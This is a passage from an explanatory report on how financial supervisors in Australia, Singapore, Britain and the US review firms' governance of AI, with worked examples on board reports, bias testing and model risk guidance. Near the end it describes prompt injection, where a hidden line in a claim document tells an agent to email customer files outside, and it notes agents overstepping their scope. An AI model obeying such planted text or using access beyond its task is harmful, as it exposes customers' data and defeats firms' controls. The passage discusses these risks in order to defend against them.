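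The head of claims is the executive accountable for the AI. That person decides when it is ready, finds the money and staff to run it safely, and stops it at 2% even when the department is short-staffed.

Before launch, risk staff challenge the department's evidence. They might find that the department counted wrong refusals only among customers who complained, and insist on a random sample. They also need a way to take disagreements with the head of claims to the board.

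Internal auditors later test whether the controls worked. For example, if wrong refusals reached 2.3% in May, the auditors find out who received the alert and how soon staff took over.

APRA expects boards to understand AI well enough to set its direction and challenge managers. It also expects them to oversee monitoring that includes suppliers. ASIC added that directors should know how much they rely on AI-generated information in their own work. For example, a director who reads only an AI summary of a board pack may miss an overdue validation reported in the full pack.

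### From no arrangements to a central strategy

ASIC placed the 23 firms it reviewed on a spectrum of maturity with three broad categories, though some firms fell between them.

| | Least mature: "latent" | Middle: decentralised | Most mature: centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy | None for AI | Business units propose single uses as needs arise | A clear strategy for the whole firm |
| Risk appetite | AI not considered | AI treated as part of existing risks | AI included explicitly |
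| Accountability | Whatever existing frameworks provide | An owner for each model or business unit, but not always an executive overall | Clear ownership across the firm, including an AI committee or council |
| Policies | General policies only | Existing policies for established kinds of AI, with ethics principles applied unevenly | AI-specific policies covering the whole life of a model |

The most mature firms generally reported to the board on AI strategy, risk and use. In a decentralised firm, every department can follow its own rules while nobody sees the combined effect. For example, a bank's collections and marketing teams might each have a well-run model for contacting customers. A customer who has missed two payments could then get a warning from collections and a credit card offer from marketing on the same day.

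ASIC did not treat decentralised governance as a failure, and thought its results depended on the strength of the firm's existing arrangements, how much AI the firm used, and whether it had considered its strategy and risk appetite. One weakness was that some firms had spread their AI rules across several documents, written at different times in response to particular problems. *Artificial Intelligence Model Risk Management* reports that some banks in Singapore dealt with this by compiling the relevant policies into a central guide.

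The spectrum ranks firms by their arrangements for overseeing AI, not by their results. A small lender with two simple models and a careful credit manager might rank below a bank with an AI council but treat its customers better. Some of the evidence for maturity also came from firms' own statements, such as that they were investing in skills.

### What makes an AI committee useful

Seven of the 23 firms had a committee or council to oversee AI, or were setting one up. ASIC viewed committees more favourably when they brought together executives from several functions and had clear authority to make decisions about AI. The weaker ones met infrequently and had poorly defined mandates.

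Several of the Singapore banks had similar forums. Their members typically came from data, risk, legal, compliance, technology, audit and the business units. The forums often set a common framework for AI risk and kept the bank's requirements up to date. They also evaluated use cases that needed input from multiple functions.

A committee benefits from a mix of members because each knows something the others don't. If a bank wants a chatbot for customers in arrears, its technology staff can judge whether it works, its lawyers know what it may promise, and its collections staff know how distressed these customers can be. But if the committee can only advise, the executive who wants the chatbot can launch it over its objections.

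Infrequent committee meetings also do harm. If a committee meets once a quarter, a team that has just missed a meeting must wait three months, which gives it a reason to call its project minor or start without approval. A committee that reviews every use of AI will cause similar delays. It is better to send it only the cases that need review by several functions, as the banks in Singapore did, and leave routine ones to the usual control staff.

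Auditors should attend without a vote, because otherwise they may later have to audit a decision they helped to make.

Neither supervisor compared results at firms with and without committees, so there is no direct evidence that committees reduce harm. A supervisor could check a committee's minutes to see whether it ever refuses, delays or changes proposals. A committee that has approved 80 proposals without doing any of these is probably providing little oversight.

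### Boards that lean on suppliers' presentations

In late 2025, APRA found that boards were strongly interested in what AI could do for productivity, efficiency and customers, but that many were still developing the technical literacy to challenge managers about its risks. In its press release, APRA said more bluntly that many boards lacked this literacy. It did not give a number of boards in either the findings or the press release.

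APRA also found that boards relied too much on vendors' presentations and summaries, and did not look closely enough at risks such as unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations. Vendors know their products well, but they want to make a sale and seldom know how the bank's staff will use the product.

Suppose a supplier tells a board that its fraud model is 99% accurate. If 50 of every 10,000 payments are fraudulent, a program that approved every payment would be right 99.5% of the time and catch no fraud. A director can challenge the supplier's claim without reading code, by asking how many of the 50 frauds the model catches and how many legitimate payments it stops.

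Banks in Singapore planned to train senior executives as well as staff. Appointing a director with technical experience can also help, although the other directors may then leave every AI question to that person. An easier step is to have the bank's own validators present to the board after the supplier, using slides that the sponsor of the purchase has not edited.

### Risk and audit teams without the skills

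APRA found that many risk and internal audit teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, and that they often checked it only after it was in use.

A small shortage of risk staff can create a large backlog. If departments propose ten uses of AI a month and risk staff can assess six, 48 will be waiting after a year, and clearing them would take eight months. Risk staff then have to let some uses go live unchecked, delay some, or shorten every assessment.

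Auditors of an AI agent also need a log of its actions and software to search it. If they read only a sample of the letters the agent sent, they would not find out, for example, that it had opened 300 customer files it had no reason to read.

APRA also found that firms often divided their checks among teams that did not work closely together. Suppose an agent answers questions about joint bank accounts. The security team confirms that the agent can open only the right accounts, and the validators confirm that its answers are accurate. But neither team might check whether the agent could give one account holder's new address to the other, a former partner that person is hiding from. APRA wants firms to coordinate their checks on security, data, models, resilience, privacy and conduct.

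Firms can train existing staff, hire specialists or pay outside reviewers. Outside reviewers can fill a gap quickly, but the firm still needs someone who can tell whether their work is good. The reviewers also shouldn't come from the consultancy that built the system.

Skilled risk staff help only if the business involves them. ASIC warned that firms are especially likely to overlook their legal obligations when they make decisions about AI without input from risk and compliance staff.

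### What a board report should contain

The better firms in ASIC's review reported periodically to the board or a board committee on AI risk as a whole. Others reported occasionally on some risks, or not at all. The table below shows part of a quarterly report for a fictional bank.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Board's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of AI in the inventory | 200 | 240 | None |
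| Uses found by an independent search that were already in the inventory | 45 of 50 (90%) | 42 of 60 (70%) | At least 90% |
| High-risk uses overdue for validation | 2 of 40 | 9 of 45 | No more than 2 |
| Uses with up-to-date monitoring results | 190 of 200 | 96 of 240 | At least 90% |
| Uses that breached a monitoring threshold | 20 | 8 | None |
| Credit model's refusals that officers overrode | 6% | 1% | Investigate below 3% or above 10% |
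| High-risk uses that depend on the largest supplier | 12 of 40 | 27 of 45 | No more than half |
| Of those, uses with a tested replacement | 9 of 12 | 9 of 27 | All |

Although the AI inventory grew by 40 uses, the search showed that its coverage had fallen to 70%, so departments are probably adopting AI without registering it. If 70% is about right, the inventory omits roughly 100 uses, and most of the other figures omit them too.

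The nine overdue validations suggest that the bank has too few validators or that owners keep putting the work off. A careless summary could hide the backlog, because if every lower-risk use is up to date, managers can truthfully report that 96% of all uses have a current validation, even though a fifth of the high-risk ones do not.

Threshold breaches fell from 20 last quarter to 8, but the bank had monitoring results for only 96 uses, about half as many as before. At last quarter's rate, 96 uses would have had about 10 breaches. Of the 12-breach drop, about 10 therefore came from checking fewer uses and only about two from better results.

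Officers may be overriding the credit model less often because it has improved or because they have stopped reading the files. To find out which, directors should ask how many deliberately planted errors the officers caught.

The share of high-risk uses that depend on the largest supplier has doubled from 30% to 60%, and 18 of those uses have no tested replacement. The board could use that last figure to spot a recovery plan that can't work.

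The bank could meet all these limits and still treat customers badly, so the report should also show how many customers AI errors affected and how many of those cases the bank has put right. For each missed limit, it should give an executive's name and a date. Given these results, the board might stop new high-risk launches until the overdue validations are finished.

### Whether personal accountability has changed practice

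Australia and the United Kingdom also make named executives personally answerable to regulators. *From awareness to action*, a note by the law firm Thomsons, explains that Australia's Financial Accountability Regime covers banks, insurers, superannuation trustees and their significant related companies. Each accountable person must take reasonable steps in carrying out their responsibilities, including where these involve AI. A lender that takes no deposits is outside the regime unless it belongs to a group the regime covers.

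Britain introduced its Senior Managers and Certification Regime in 2016, when public confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis, according to the government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026). Naming the executives responsible doesn't by itself prevent gaps in responsibility. For example, the head of operations might be responsible for keeping a credit model running, while the head of lending assumes that the head of operations is also responsible for loans the model wrongly refuses.

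In theory, an executive who could be penalised will insist on a complete inventory and stop a model that nobody understands, but they might instead collect documents that prove "reasonable steps" and learn little about the model. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* raises the question of whether a senior manager may rely on a general understanding of an AI tool or must understand its more complex features. A sensible minimum would be to know what the tool decides, whom it works badly for and who can stop it.

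British regulators have been slow to settle such questions. FD Capital's *AI, Accountability and SM&CR for Finance Leaders* quotes David Geale, an FCA executive director, telling Parliament's Treasury Committee that individuals are "on the hook" for harm from AI. Mortgage Solutions' *Regulators and govt are not doing enough to manage AI risks* (2026) reported that in January 2026 the committee asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year what level of assurance it expects from senior managers. TheCityUK's *FCA review into the long term impact of AI* shows that members of the industry body disagreed about how much more guidance they needed, with some wanting worked scenarios and others wanting clarification only where there was evidence of a problem.

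The FCA's October guidance covered governance and accountability, according to LawFuel. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argued in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that it did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reported that in November the FCA reminded firms that they and their senior managers remain responsible when they use AI agents.

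There is little evidence that either regime has changed how firms oversee AI. In the 2024 British survey, 84% of firms using AI had someone accountable for their AI framework, but there is no comparable figure from before the regime or from firms outside it. According to a press alert in *Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026), the FCA's October paper found unclear accountability and weak oversight. If that is right, ten years of personal accountability have not made responsibility for AI clear. FD Capital, which recruits finance directors, knew of no enforcement case that had set a precedent.

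Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables described caution among risk staff, and fear of liability may explain some of it. That caution could prevent harm or only add paperwork.

The Australian evidence is no stronger. ASIC collected its list of use cases before the regime took effect for banks in March 2024, and APRA did its review after the regime began to apply to insurers and superannuation trustees in March 2025. APRA still found that governance had not kept pace, but the two reviews differ too much for a comparison to show the regime's effect. *FAR is live*, a note by MinterEllison, a law firm that advises on the regime, argued that many firms had drawn up their maps of executives' responsibilities without foreseeing how far generative AI would spread.

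In June 2026, APRA (2026) and ASIC (2026) announced changes that will reduce reporting for 4,500 accountable people, which they aim to make by the end of the year. Firms will no longer have to list accountable people's direct reports in those maps. The regulators will also drop the prescribed list of key functions that firms must assign to accountable people, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *APRA and ASIC announce welcome reforms to the Financial Accountability Regime*. In 2024, ASIC asked firms whether they considered AI in those functions when they assigned responsibility.

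The regulators say the changes will not lower accountability standards, and executives will still have to take reasonable steps. But supervisors will find less information in the regime's own records about who is accountable for a particular model, and will depend more on the firm's AI inventory to name the owner.

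## What US examinations and audits show

US agencies have reviewed AI oversight across firms, but none appears to have published a review like those from ASIC, MAS and APRA. The OCC studied AI at seven large banks from 2019 to 2023, and the main public account of the results is one paragraph in *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Federal Reserve told GAO that it had also done thematic reviews, but GAO reported no findings from them.

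### Why there is no US equivalent

Part of the reason is that the United States divides supervision among many bodies. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examine banks, and the National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) examines credit unions. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) checks how lenders treat consumers, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examines investment advisers. States supervise insurers. State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

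Because supervision is divided, no single US agency could study banks, insurers and pension trustees together, as APRA did. But each agency could still publish a review of the firms it supervises, so the division doesn't explain why the OCC released so little.

Confidentiality also limits what the public learns from examinations. A US bank's examination report belongs to the agency that wrote it, and the bank generally may not publish it. Secrecy encourages banks to be frank and avoids alarming depositors about problems that a bank can still fix. An agency can publish findings without names, as the CFPB does, but when the findings cover only seven large banks, readers might guess which bank had which weakness.

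Findings about AI are also scattered across different kinds of examination. Officials told GAO that bank examiners typically look at AI as part of a broader examination of safety, IT or legal compliance, and only if their planning identifies it as relevant. An examiner who finds an untested fraud model might record it as an IT weakness, so someone counting AI failures later could easily miss it.

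### The OCC's review of seven large banks

GAO reported that many of the seven banks managed the risks of their AI and machine learning models satisfactorily. But the OCC found that some banks' risk assessments did not explicitly cover risks particular to AI. Some banks had classified their AI models as low risk, which could mean less frequent evaluation and looser controls. A low rating may be right for a model that sorts emails, but GAO did not describe the models, so readers cannot judge whether the ratings were appropriate.

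All seven banks gave the OCC limited information about how they checked for bias. They may have done little testing, or tested and kept poor records. A bank might also hesitate to hand over results that could support a discrimination claim.

During the review, the OCC issued no "matters requiring attention", which are formal notices that a bank must correct a deficient practice. It made observations and recommendations instead, so the lack of notices does not mean it found nothing wrong. Across all its work, the OCC had issued 17 such notices related to AI since its 2020 financial year.

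GAO did not report how many examinations covered AI, so it is hard to judge whether 17 notices is a lot. Assuming each notice came from a different examination, examiners would have found a serious weakness in about a third of 50 examinations, but in fewer than 2% of 1,000.

The number of notices may also fall without any improvement at banks. In October 2026 the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. If examiners found 20 weaknesses every year and the higher threshold cut the number of notices they issued from ten to four, the count would fall by 60% even though the banks had the same weaknesses.

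### Credit-scoring models and less discriminatory alternatives

The most detailed US findings are in the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), a January issue about lenders that use credit-scoring models, including some built with machine learning. To keep lenders anonymous, the CFPB writes about "institutions" in the plural even when a finding concerns only one. Its findings therefore show that a problem existed, but not how common it was.

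CFPB examiners analysed credit card lenders' decisions and found that Black and Hispanic applicants fared worse than white applicants in both approvals and pricing. Some of the scoring models contributed to the differences. The examiners measured unequal results directly, whereas ASIC reviewed what firms did to prevent them.

The examiners then looked for less discriminatory alternatives, meaning models that serve the lender's business need about as well with smaller differences between groups. They searched automatically with free, publicly available software, without changing the lender's credit strategy or type of machine learning. For most of the models reviewed, they found an alternative that appeared to reduce the differences meaningfully and predict about as well.

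The next table shows what such an alternative might look like for an invented lender with 10,000 applicants.

| | Lender's model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A (8,000 applicants) | 5,200 (65%) | 5,040 (63%) |
| Approved in group B (2,000 applicants) | 800 (40%) | 960 (48%) |
| Total approved | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Defaults among approved applicants | 300 (5.0%) | 306 (5.1%) |

The alternative narrows the gap between the groups' approval rates from 25 percentage points to 15. It leads to six more defaults, which would cost $30,000 at $5,000 each, but chance could easily explain a difference that small. The total of 306 defaults would also be partly an estimate, because the alternative approves some people the lender refused, and nobody knows whether they would have repaid.

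Someone still has to decide whether 5.1% is close enough to 5.0%. The CFPB's examiners told the card lenders to document the business need each model serves and the standard for judging whether it meets that need. They also told the lenders to search for alternatives when a model produced unequal results and to record why they chose the model they used. Without a written standard, a lender could reject every alternative as slightly less accurate.

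The CFPB did not publish the size of the differences it found or the accuracy of the alternative models, so outsiders can't check what it meant by "comparable" performance. The lenders had begun to set up searches for such models, but the CFPB did not report whether any lender had replaced a model.

A supplier gave GAO a much more favourable account, saying that credit unions using its AI model had reported a 40% increase in approvals for women and people of colour. The supplier has a commercial interest in the claim, and the figure doesn't show that the gap between groups narrowed. If approval rates rose from 50% to 70% in one group and from 60% to 84% in another, both would have increased by 40%, but the gap would have grown from 10 to 14 percentage points.

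### A thousand inputs and the reasons for refusal

Some of the models that the CFPB examined at car lenders used more than a thousand inputs, including data that lenders don't traditionally use for credit scoring. The lenders had no process to ensure that staff adequately reviewed inputs for discrimination before including them. They kept an input if their analysis suggested it improved accuracy at all, and they did not have to measure by how much.

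Examiners warned that it was hard to monitor whether inputs, alone or in combination, acted as a proxy for a characteristic such as race. A thousand inputs can form 499,500 pairs, so staff can't check the combinations by hand. Cutting inputs that add almost nothing to accuracy would make monitoring easier, and the lender would probably lose little.

US law also requires lenders to give refused applicants specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB found that car lenders had not validated their methods for choosing those reasons. A lender may use a separate tool to explain a complex model's decision, but it must be able to show that the tool is accurate. In Cickovic and Serafino's experiment, popular explanation tools often ranked inputs wrongly when the inputs were related, as many will be in a model with more than a thousand inputs.

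A lender could take 200 refusals, change the factor named in each letter to a level typical of approved applicants, and check whether the applicant's score rises. If it doesn't rise in 40 cases, a fifth of the letters probably named something that made no difference. Applicants who received those letters might spend months paying off a debt that had not affected their scores.

After the examinations, the car lenders updated their policies on refusal reasons and sent the CFPB reports on their validation work, which examiners were still reviewing in January 2025.

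### Penalties and letters to individual firms

GAO reported that the CFPB had taken six AI-related enforcement actions since 2020. In 2022 the CFPB acted against a large bank whose automated fraud detection system had unlawfully frozen customers' accounts. The case is evidence of actual harm, which the reviews in Australia and Singapore did not measure, but one case can't establish how often such systems go wrong.

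The NCUA wrote to a credit union about an AI-driven programme that approved loans instantly without traditional steps such as verifying income. The agency found the credit union's governance, reporting and risk mitigation insufficient. The AI seems to have replaced a check that would have caught some of its mistakes.

GAO also found that the NCUA, unlike the bank regulators, has only limited guidance on managing model risk and no authority to examine the services that other companies provide to credit unions. If a credit union buys a faulty lending model, the NCUA can question the credit union but cannot examine the supplier's work.

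### Investment advisers and brokers

In 2023 the SEC examined the AI disclosures and governance of about 30 investment advisers. SEC officials told GAO that most of the advisers had no comprehensive policies and procedures for their use of AI, and that several had misrepresented that use. The SEC was partly looking for advisers to examine more intensively, so it may have picked ones it already had concerns about.

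The SEC brought at least eight AI-related enforcement actions in 2023 and 2024, some over false claims about using AI. The false-claim cases are better evidence of how firms advertise than of how they oversee AI, since an adviser that falsely claims to choose shares with AI may have no AI to oversee. An accurate AI inventory would still let compliance staff check an advertisement's claims about AI before it appears.

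The SEC's examination priorities for 2027 cover threats from "super intelligence", according to Almazora's *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (2026). The priorities show firms where examiners plan to look, but they are not evidence of what examiners will find.

FINRA, which oversees brokers, published its latest annual oversight report on 7 December 2026. A quarter of its member firms had reported using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier (Almazora, 2026: *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The figure measures use rather than oversight, and it omits firms that don't know their staff use chatbots.

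FINRA warned that AI agents can go beyond their intended scope and compound their own errors. Its suggested safeguards include keeping detailed activity logs, giving someone clear authority to shut an agent down, and blocking agents from systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A broker that blocked this access would avoid some of the worst failures but couldn't use an agent even to update a customer's address.

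According to FINRA's announcement, the previous year's report identified the relevant rules for each topic, summarised findings from recent oversight and outlined effective practices FINRA had seen at firms. Only the findings and practices are evidence of what firms do. In a note on that report, the law firm Debevoise advised firms to consider training staff and providing approved AI tools to reduce unsupervised use. That advice does not establish that staff at American brokers use AI outside approved controls, as APRA found staff doing at Australian firms.

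### SR 11-7 and the guidance that replaced it

For 15 years, US banks' main guide to model risk was SR 11-7, guidance that the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. The guidance set out principles for developing, validating and governing models of all kinds, and officials told GAO that it could apply to AI, depending on the circumstances. Banks and their service providers relied heavily on it, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

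The three agencies replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the joint guidance attached to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They expect the new version to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Smaller banks may still need it if they use unusually many models or unusually complex ones, or if their business goes beyond traditional community banking.

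The agencies also stated that they will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or an unsafe practice. If a bank has never validated its credit model, for example, an examiner who objects would have to show that the omission was unsafe or broke a law, such as the ban on discrimination in lending. That is harder to show before the model has caused visible losses or unequal results.

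The new guidance is also more flexible about who validates a model. The agencies still want reviewers who are independent enough to be objective, but they care more about how rigorous the validation is than where in the organisation the validators work. This could help a bank with few specialists, but it could also let a bank present a colleague's friendly review as validation, so examiners would need to read the work itself.

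Much the same principles apply to suppliers' models. A bank that can't see the code should still learn about the model's design, data and performance, then monitor its results. The agencies describe a model inventory as common industry practice, and want it to contain enough information to understand the risks of each model and of all models together. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models.

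### Generative AI and agents

The April 2026 guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other kinds of AI. If a bank replaces a statistical model for sorting complaints with a large language model, the guidance may therefore no longer apply to that task, even though the new system is harder to test. *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026) reports that state attorneys general want Congress to move in the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

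On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that applies mainly to generative AI and agents. The OCC calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, but the term covers everything that US law already defined as AI. The OCC used AI to help write the framework, and a person reviewed, edited and approved the text.

The framework suggests rating AI by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank gives it and how closely people supervise it. The OCC points out that a simple agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents. This approach corrects a weakness in rating systems that give points for technical complexity.

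Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework also separates two forms of human oversight. With a human "in the loop", someone approves an output or action before it takes effect. With a human "on the loop", someone watches the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If an agent sends 600 payments a minute and a supervisor needs 30 seconds to stop it, 300 payments will go out after the supervisor notices a problem. The supervisor's practical ability to intervene therefore depends on how many of those payments the bank can reverse.

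The framework consists of considerations for examiners and, according to Morrison Foerster, creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks. The OCC also told examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks don't have to define a separate risk appetite for it.

Four federal agencies are also rewriting their guidance on managing suppliers and have extended the comment deadline to 16 December 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The new version will be non-binding too. The state bank regulators' umbrella group has published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, as Pape reported.

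State insurance regulators have surveyed insurers about AI and developed a tool for evaluating how insurers govern it. The surveys record what insurers report about themselves, and the tool helps examiners ask questions, so neither is a substitute for published examination findings.

PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (June 2026) relayed a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, that OCC and Federal Reserve examiners had asked whether AI could reach or infer data beyond its permitted limits, whether banks could shut it down, and whether suppliers' subcontractors met the banks' own standards.

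*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that by October three US regulators were asking banks whether they used Chinese AI and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The questions show what worries supervisors, but the banks' answers are confidential.

There is little public evidence of how US firms control generative AI. In 2025, representatives of one large bank told GAO that its tendency to invent facts was a key reason banks avoided using it for tasks that need high accuracy, such as deciding who gets credit. That is one bank's description of the industry, and practice may have changed since.

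### Which foreign findings also appear in the United States

The table compares weaknesses that supervisors found in Australia or Britain with public evidence from US firms. It leaves out US guidance, warnings and examination questions.

| Weakness found abroad | Public evidence from US firms |
|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete AI policies | Most of about 30 investment advisers in 2023 (GAO) |
| Risk ratings that do not fit the AI | Some of seven large banks, 2019–2023 (GAO) |
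| Weak checks for bias | Card and car lenders (CFPB); limited information from all seven large banks (GAO) |
| Decisions that firms cannot reliably explain | Car lenders that had not validated their reasons for refusal (CFPB) |
| Poor governance and reporting | One credit union's instant loan programme (GAO) |
| AI missing from inventories | None |
| Weak monitoring for drift and control of changes | None |
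| Untested plans to replace a supplier | None |
| Boards and auditors without the skills to challenge AI | None |

The US evidence is strongest on lending discrimination and the reasons lenders give for refusing credit, probably because US law sets specific requirements that examiners can test. They can compare approval rates between groups or check whether a stated reason was accurate. They have no equally specific rule for how much a director should know about AI.

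"None" in the table does not mean that US firms do better, because GAO did not list the subjects of the OCC's 17 notices, which could include missing inventories or failed monitoring. Outsiders also cannot check how often bank staff catch AI's errors, or whether a bank that told examiners it could shut down an AI system has ever tried to do so.

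## What the findings imply for more capable AI

Most of the AI in these reviews was simple by the standards of late 2026. ASIC found that most use cases in operation relied on established techniques whose results firms could explain. Firms now give AI longer tasks and more freedom to act, so it matters whether the failures that supervisors found with simpler AI predict failures with stronger AI.

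Weak oversight of current AI probably predicts weak oversight of more capable AI where both need the same work. For example, a bank that cannot list its 50 models is unlikely to keep track of 500 agents. But a firm that neglected a tool because it could do little harm may take more care over a dangerous one, so the prediction is weaker in that case.

Good oversight of simple AI doesn't guarantee good oversight of more capable AI. A lender can check its credit scores against later defaults, but if it uses an AI agent to investigate complaints, no later event will show whether each finding was right.

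### ASIC's grid of AI use and governance

ASIC compared how much AI each of its 23 firms used with how mature the firm's governance was.

| | Less mature governance | More mature governance |
|---|---|---|
| Significant use of AI | 2 firms (governance lagged) | 8 firms (broadly aligned) |
| Little use of AI | 9 firms (broadly aligned) | 4 firms (governance led) |

Eight of the ten heavier users of AI had mature governance, compared with four of the 13 lighter users. Firms therefore seem to build controls as they use more AI, although ASIC had expected governance to match AI use more closely.

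The most advanced AI was mainly at well-prepared firms. The eight firms with heavy use and mature governance had 41 of the 48 generative AI use cases in operation or development. Neither of the two lagging firms, both relatively small, was using or developing generative AI. In this sample, the firms with the worst governance used simple AI, so the grid doesn't show that firms govern AI poorly because it is advanced.

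The nine firms with little AI and immature governance count as "aligned" in the grid only because they have little AI to govern. If all nine expanded their use of AI before improving their controls, the number of lagging firms would rise from two to 11, almost half the sample, without any firm's governance getting worse. In 2023, most of the nine had limited plans to expand, but suppliers have since added AI to software that many firms already use.

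Of the 14 firms that planned to use more AI, 13 were still planning or making improvements to their governance. It is encouraging that nearly all of them saw the need, but an unfinished policy does not protect customers affected by a model already in use. ASIC has not published a follow-up showing whether the firms finished these improvements before they expanded their use of AI.

### Why APRA's findings do not prove a trend

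Two years later, APRA found that few of the large institutions it studied had put AI governance into practice, whereas ASIC had found only two of 23 firms lagging. These results can't show whether governance got better or worse, because the two supervisors chose different kinds of firms, looked at different uses of AI and had different aims.

ASIC judged each firm's governance against the AI that the firm used in 2023, and partly against the other firms in its sample. APRA judged governance against what large institutions were doing with AI in late 2025. A bank that checked its models once a year could therefore have looked adequate to ASIC when it used only credit scorecards, and inadequate to APRA after it introduced AI agents, even though its controls had not changed.

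For that bank, the gap would have widened. Nobody knows how many real firms this happened at. ASIC could find out by asking the same 23 firms its original questions again and comparing the new answers with the earlier ones, which it still has.

APRA found weak governance at some of the largest institutions in Australia, so money alone evidently does not solve the problem. ASIC's review is less useful for explaining the gap because its two lagging firms were small, and a shortage of money and specialists might have been the cause.

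### Security flaws that AI finds faster than firms can fix them

The clearest evidence that more capable AI strains firms' controls comes from computer security. A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026) describes a multi-firm review, published by the FCA in September 2026, of how firms use and prepare for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Firms told the FCA that AI was finding weaknesses in their software and systems faster than they could respond.

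Suppose AI reports 400 possible flaws to a bank in one month. Experts spend an hour on each, dismiss 280 and confirm 120. Repairing and testing each confirmed flaw takes 10 hours.

| Work | Hours |
|---|---|
| Checking the 280 false alarms | 280 |
| Checking the 120 real flaws | 120 |
| Repairing the 120 real flaws | 1,200 |
| Total | 1,600 |

A model that raised no false alarms would save only 280 hours, or 17.5% of the work, but one that found twice as many real flaws would add 1,320 hours. AI could write some of the repairs, but the bank would still have to test them, because a hurried change can cause an outage.

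AI also makes it harder to decide what to fix first. Firms told the FCA that AI can combine several flaws rated low-severity into a serious attack. For example, one flaw might reveal employees' usernames and another allow unlimited password guesses. A firm that repairs flaws strictly in order of severity could leave both open for months. Several firms said they now pay more attention to what an attack would disrupt.

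The flaws were there before AI found them, and a firm is better off knowing about them. But attackers can use similar models to find them too. If a firm repairs serious flaws within 30 days and attackers need 60 days to exploit them, its policy works. If AI cuts the attackers' time to three days, the same policy leaves the firm exposed for 27 days. APRA found that institutions' timetables for installing repairs were not consistently fast enough for the faster threat.

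In a joint May 2026 statement, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury urged firms to consider automated defences that work about as fast as AI-driven attacks. The statement created no formal requirements, but Baker McKenzie's *FCA reinforces supervisory expectations for frontier AI* (2026) advised firms to expect supervisors to judge their controls against a more demanding threat. An existing rule can therefore become harder to meet even if its wording stays the same.

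The FCA's review summarises what firms reported and gives no counts of firms, flaws or delays. Its participants may also have been more advanced than most firms. Still, firms have little reason to invent a backlog of security repairs, and APRA described the same difficulty in Australia.

The review also supports inferring future failures from present ones. Firms said the value of frontier AI depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people around it. They said AI was a test of, among other things, how well a firm knows its own systems and whether its risks have clear owners. When AI finds a flaw in a piece of software, a firm with a poor inventory of its systems may not know which ones contain that software or who should repair them.

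### Access controls for agents

APRA found that large institutions had not yet adapted their identity and access management systems to AI agents. Those systems largely determine how much damage an agent can do, because an agent that misunderstands its task can change only the records it can access.

Firms designed access controls for employees. A new employee receives a login and a role that determines which files they can open, and the login ends when they leave. An AI agent may instead work through an employee's account, so the files it opens are logged under the employee's name. It may also keep its access long after a project ends, because the personnel department has no leaving date for it.

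Many permissions are safe only because people are slow. Suppose a claims handler may open any of an insurer's 200,000 customer files, but opens about 40 a day. At that rate, opening them all would take 5,000 working days, or roughly 20 years. An AI agent with the same permission, opening one file a second, would need less than two and a half days. The insurer could let the agent open only the file for its current claim and withdraw that permission when the claim closes.

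Two permissions that are harmless separately can be dangerous when one agent holds both. An insurer might have one employee change customers' bank details and another approve payments, so that neither can divert money alone. If both employees delegate their work to the same agent, that protection disappears, even though nobody has changed any permissions.

Attackers can also turn an agent's access against the firm. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. For example, an attacker could add a line to a claim document telling the agent to email customer files to an outside address. APRA lists prompt injection and the misuse of autonomous agents among the common routes of attack. Firms can train agents to ignore such instructions and test whether they do, but a trained agent may still sometimes follow them, so removing its ability to email outsiders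 is safer.

APRA expects firms to tightly control accounts with special powers, test security and place specific controls on what agents do. Some firms in the FCA's review already saw value in limiting models' permissions and requiring human approval for riskier actions.

Customers' own agents create a further problem. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* (2026) reported that Chia Der Jiun, who heads MAS, advised consumers in November not to share their financial logins with agents. Chia said there were not enough safeguards to ensure that agents act safely and follow instructions. When an agent uses a customer's login, the bank may be unable to tell the agent from the customer. If so, the bank can't give the agent narrower powers than the customer has, such as paying bills of up to $200 to companies the customer has paid before.

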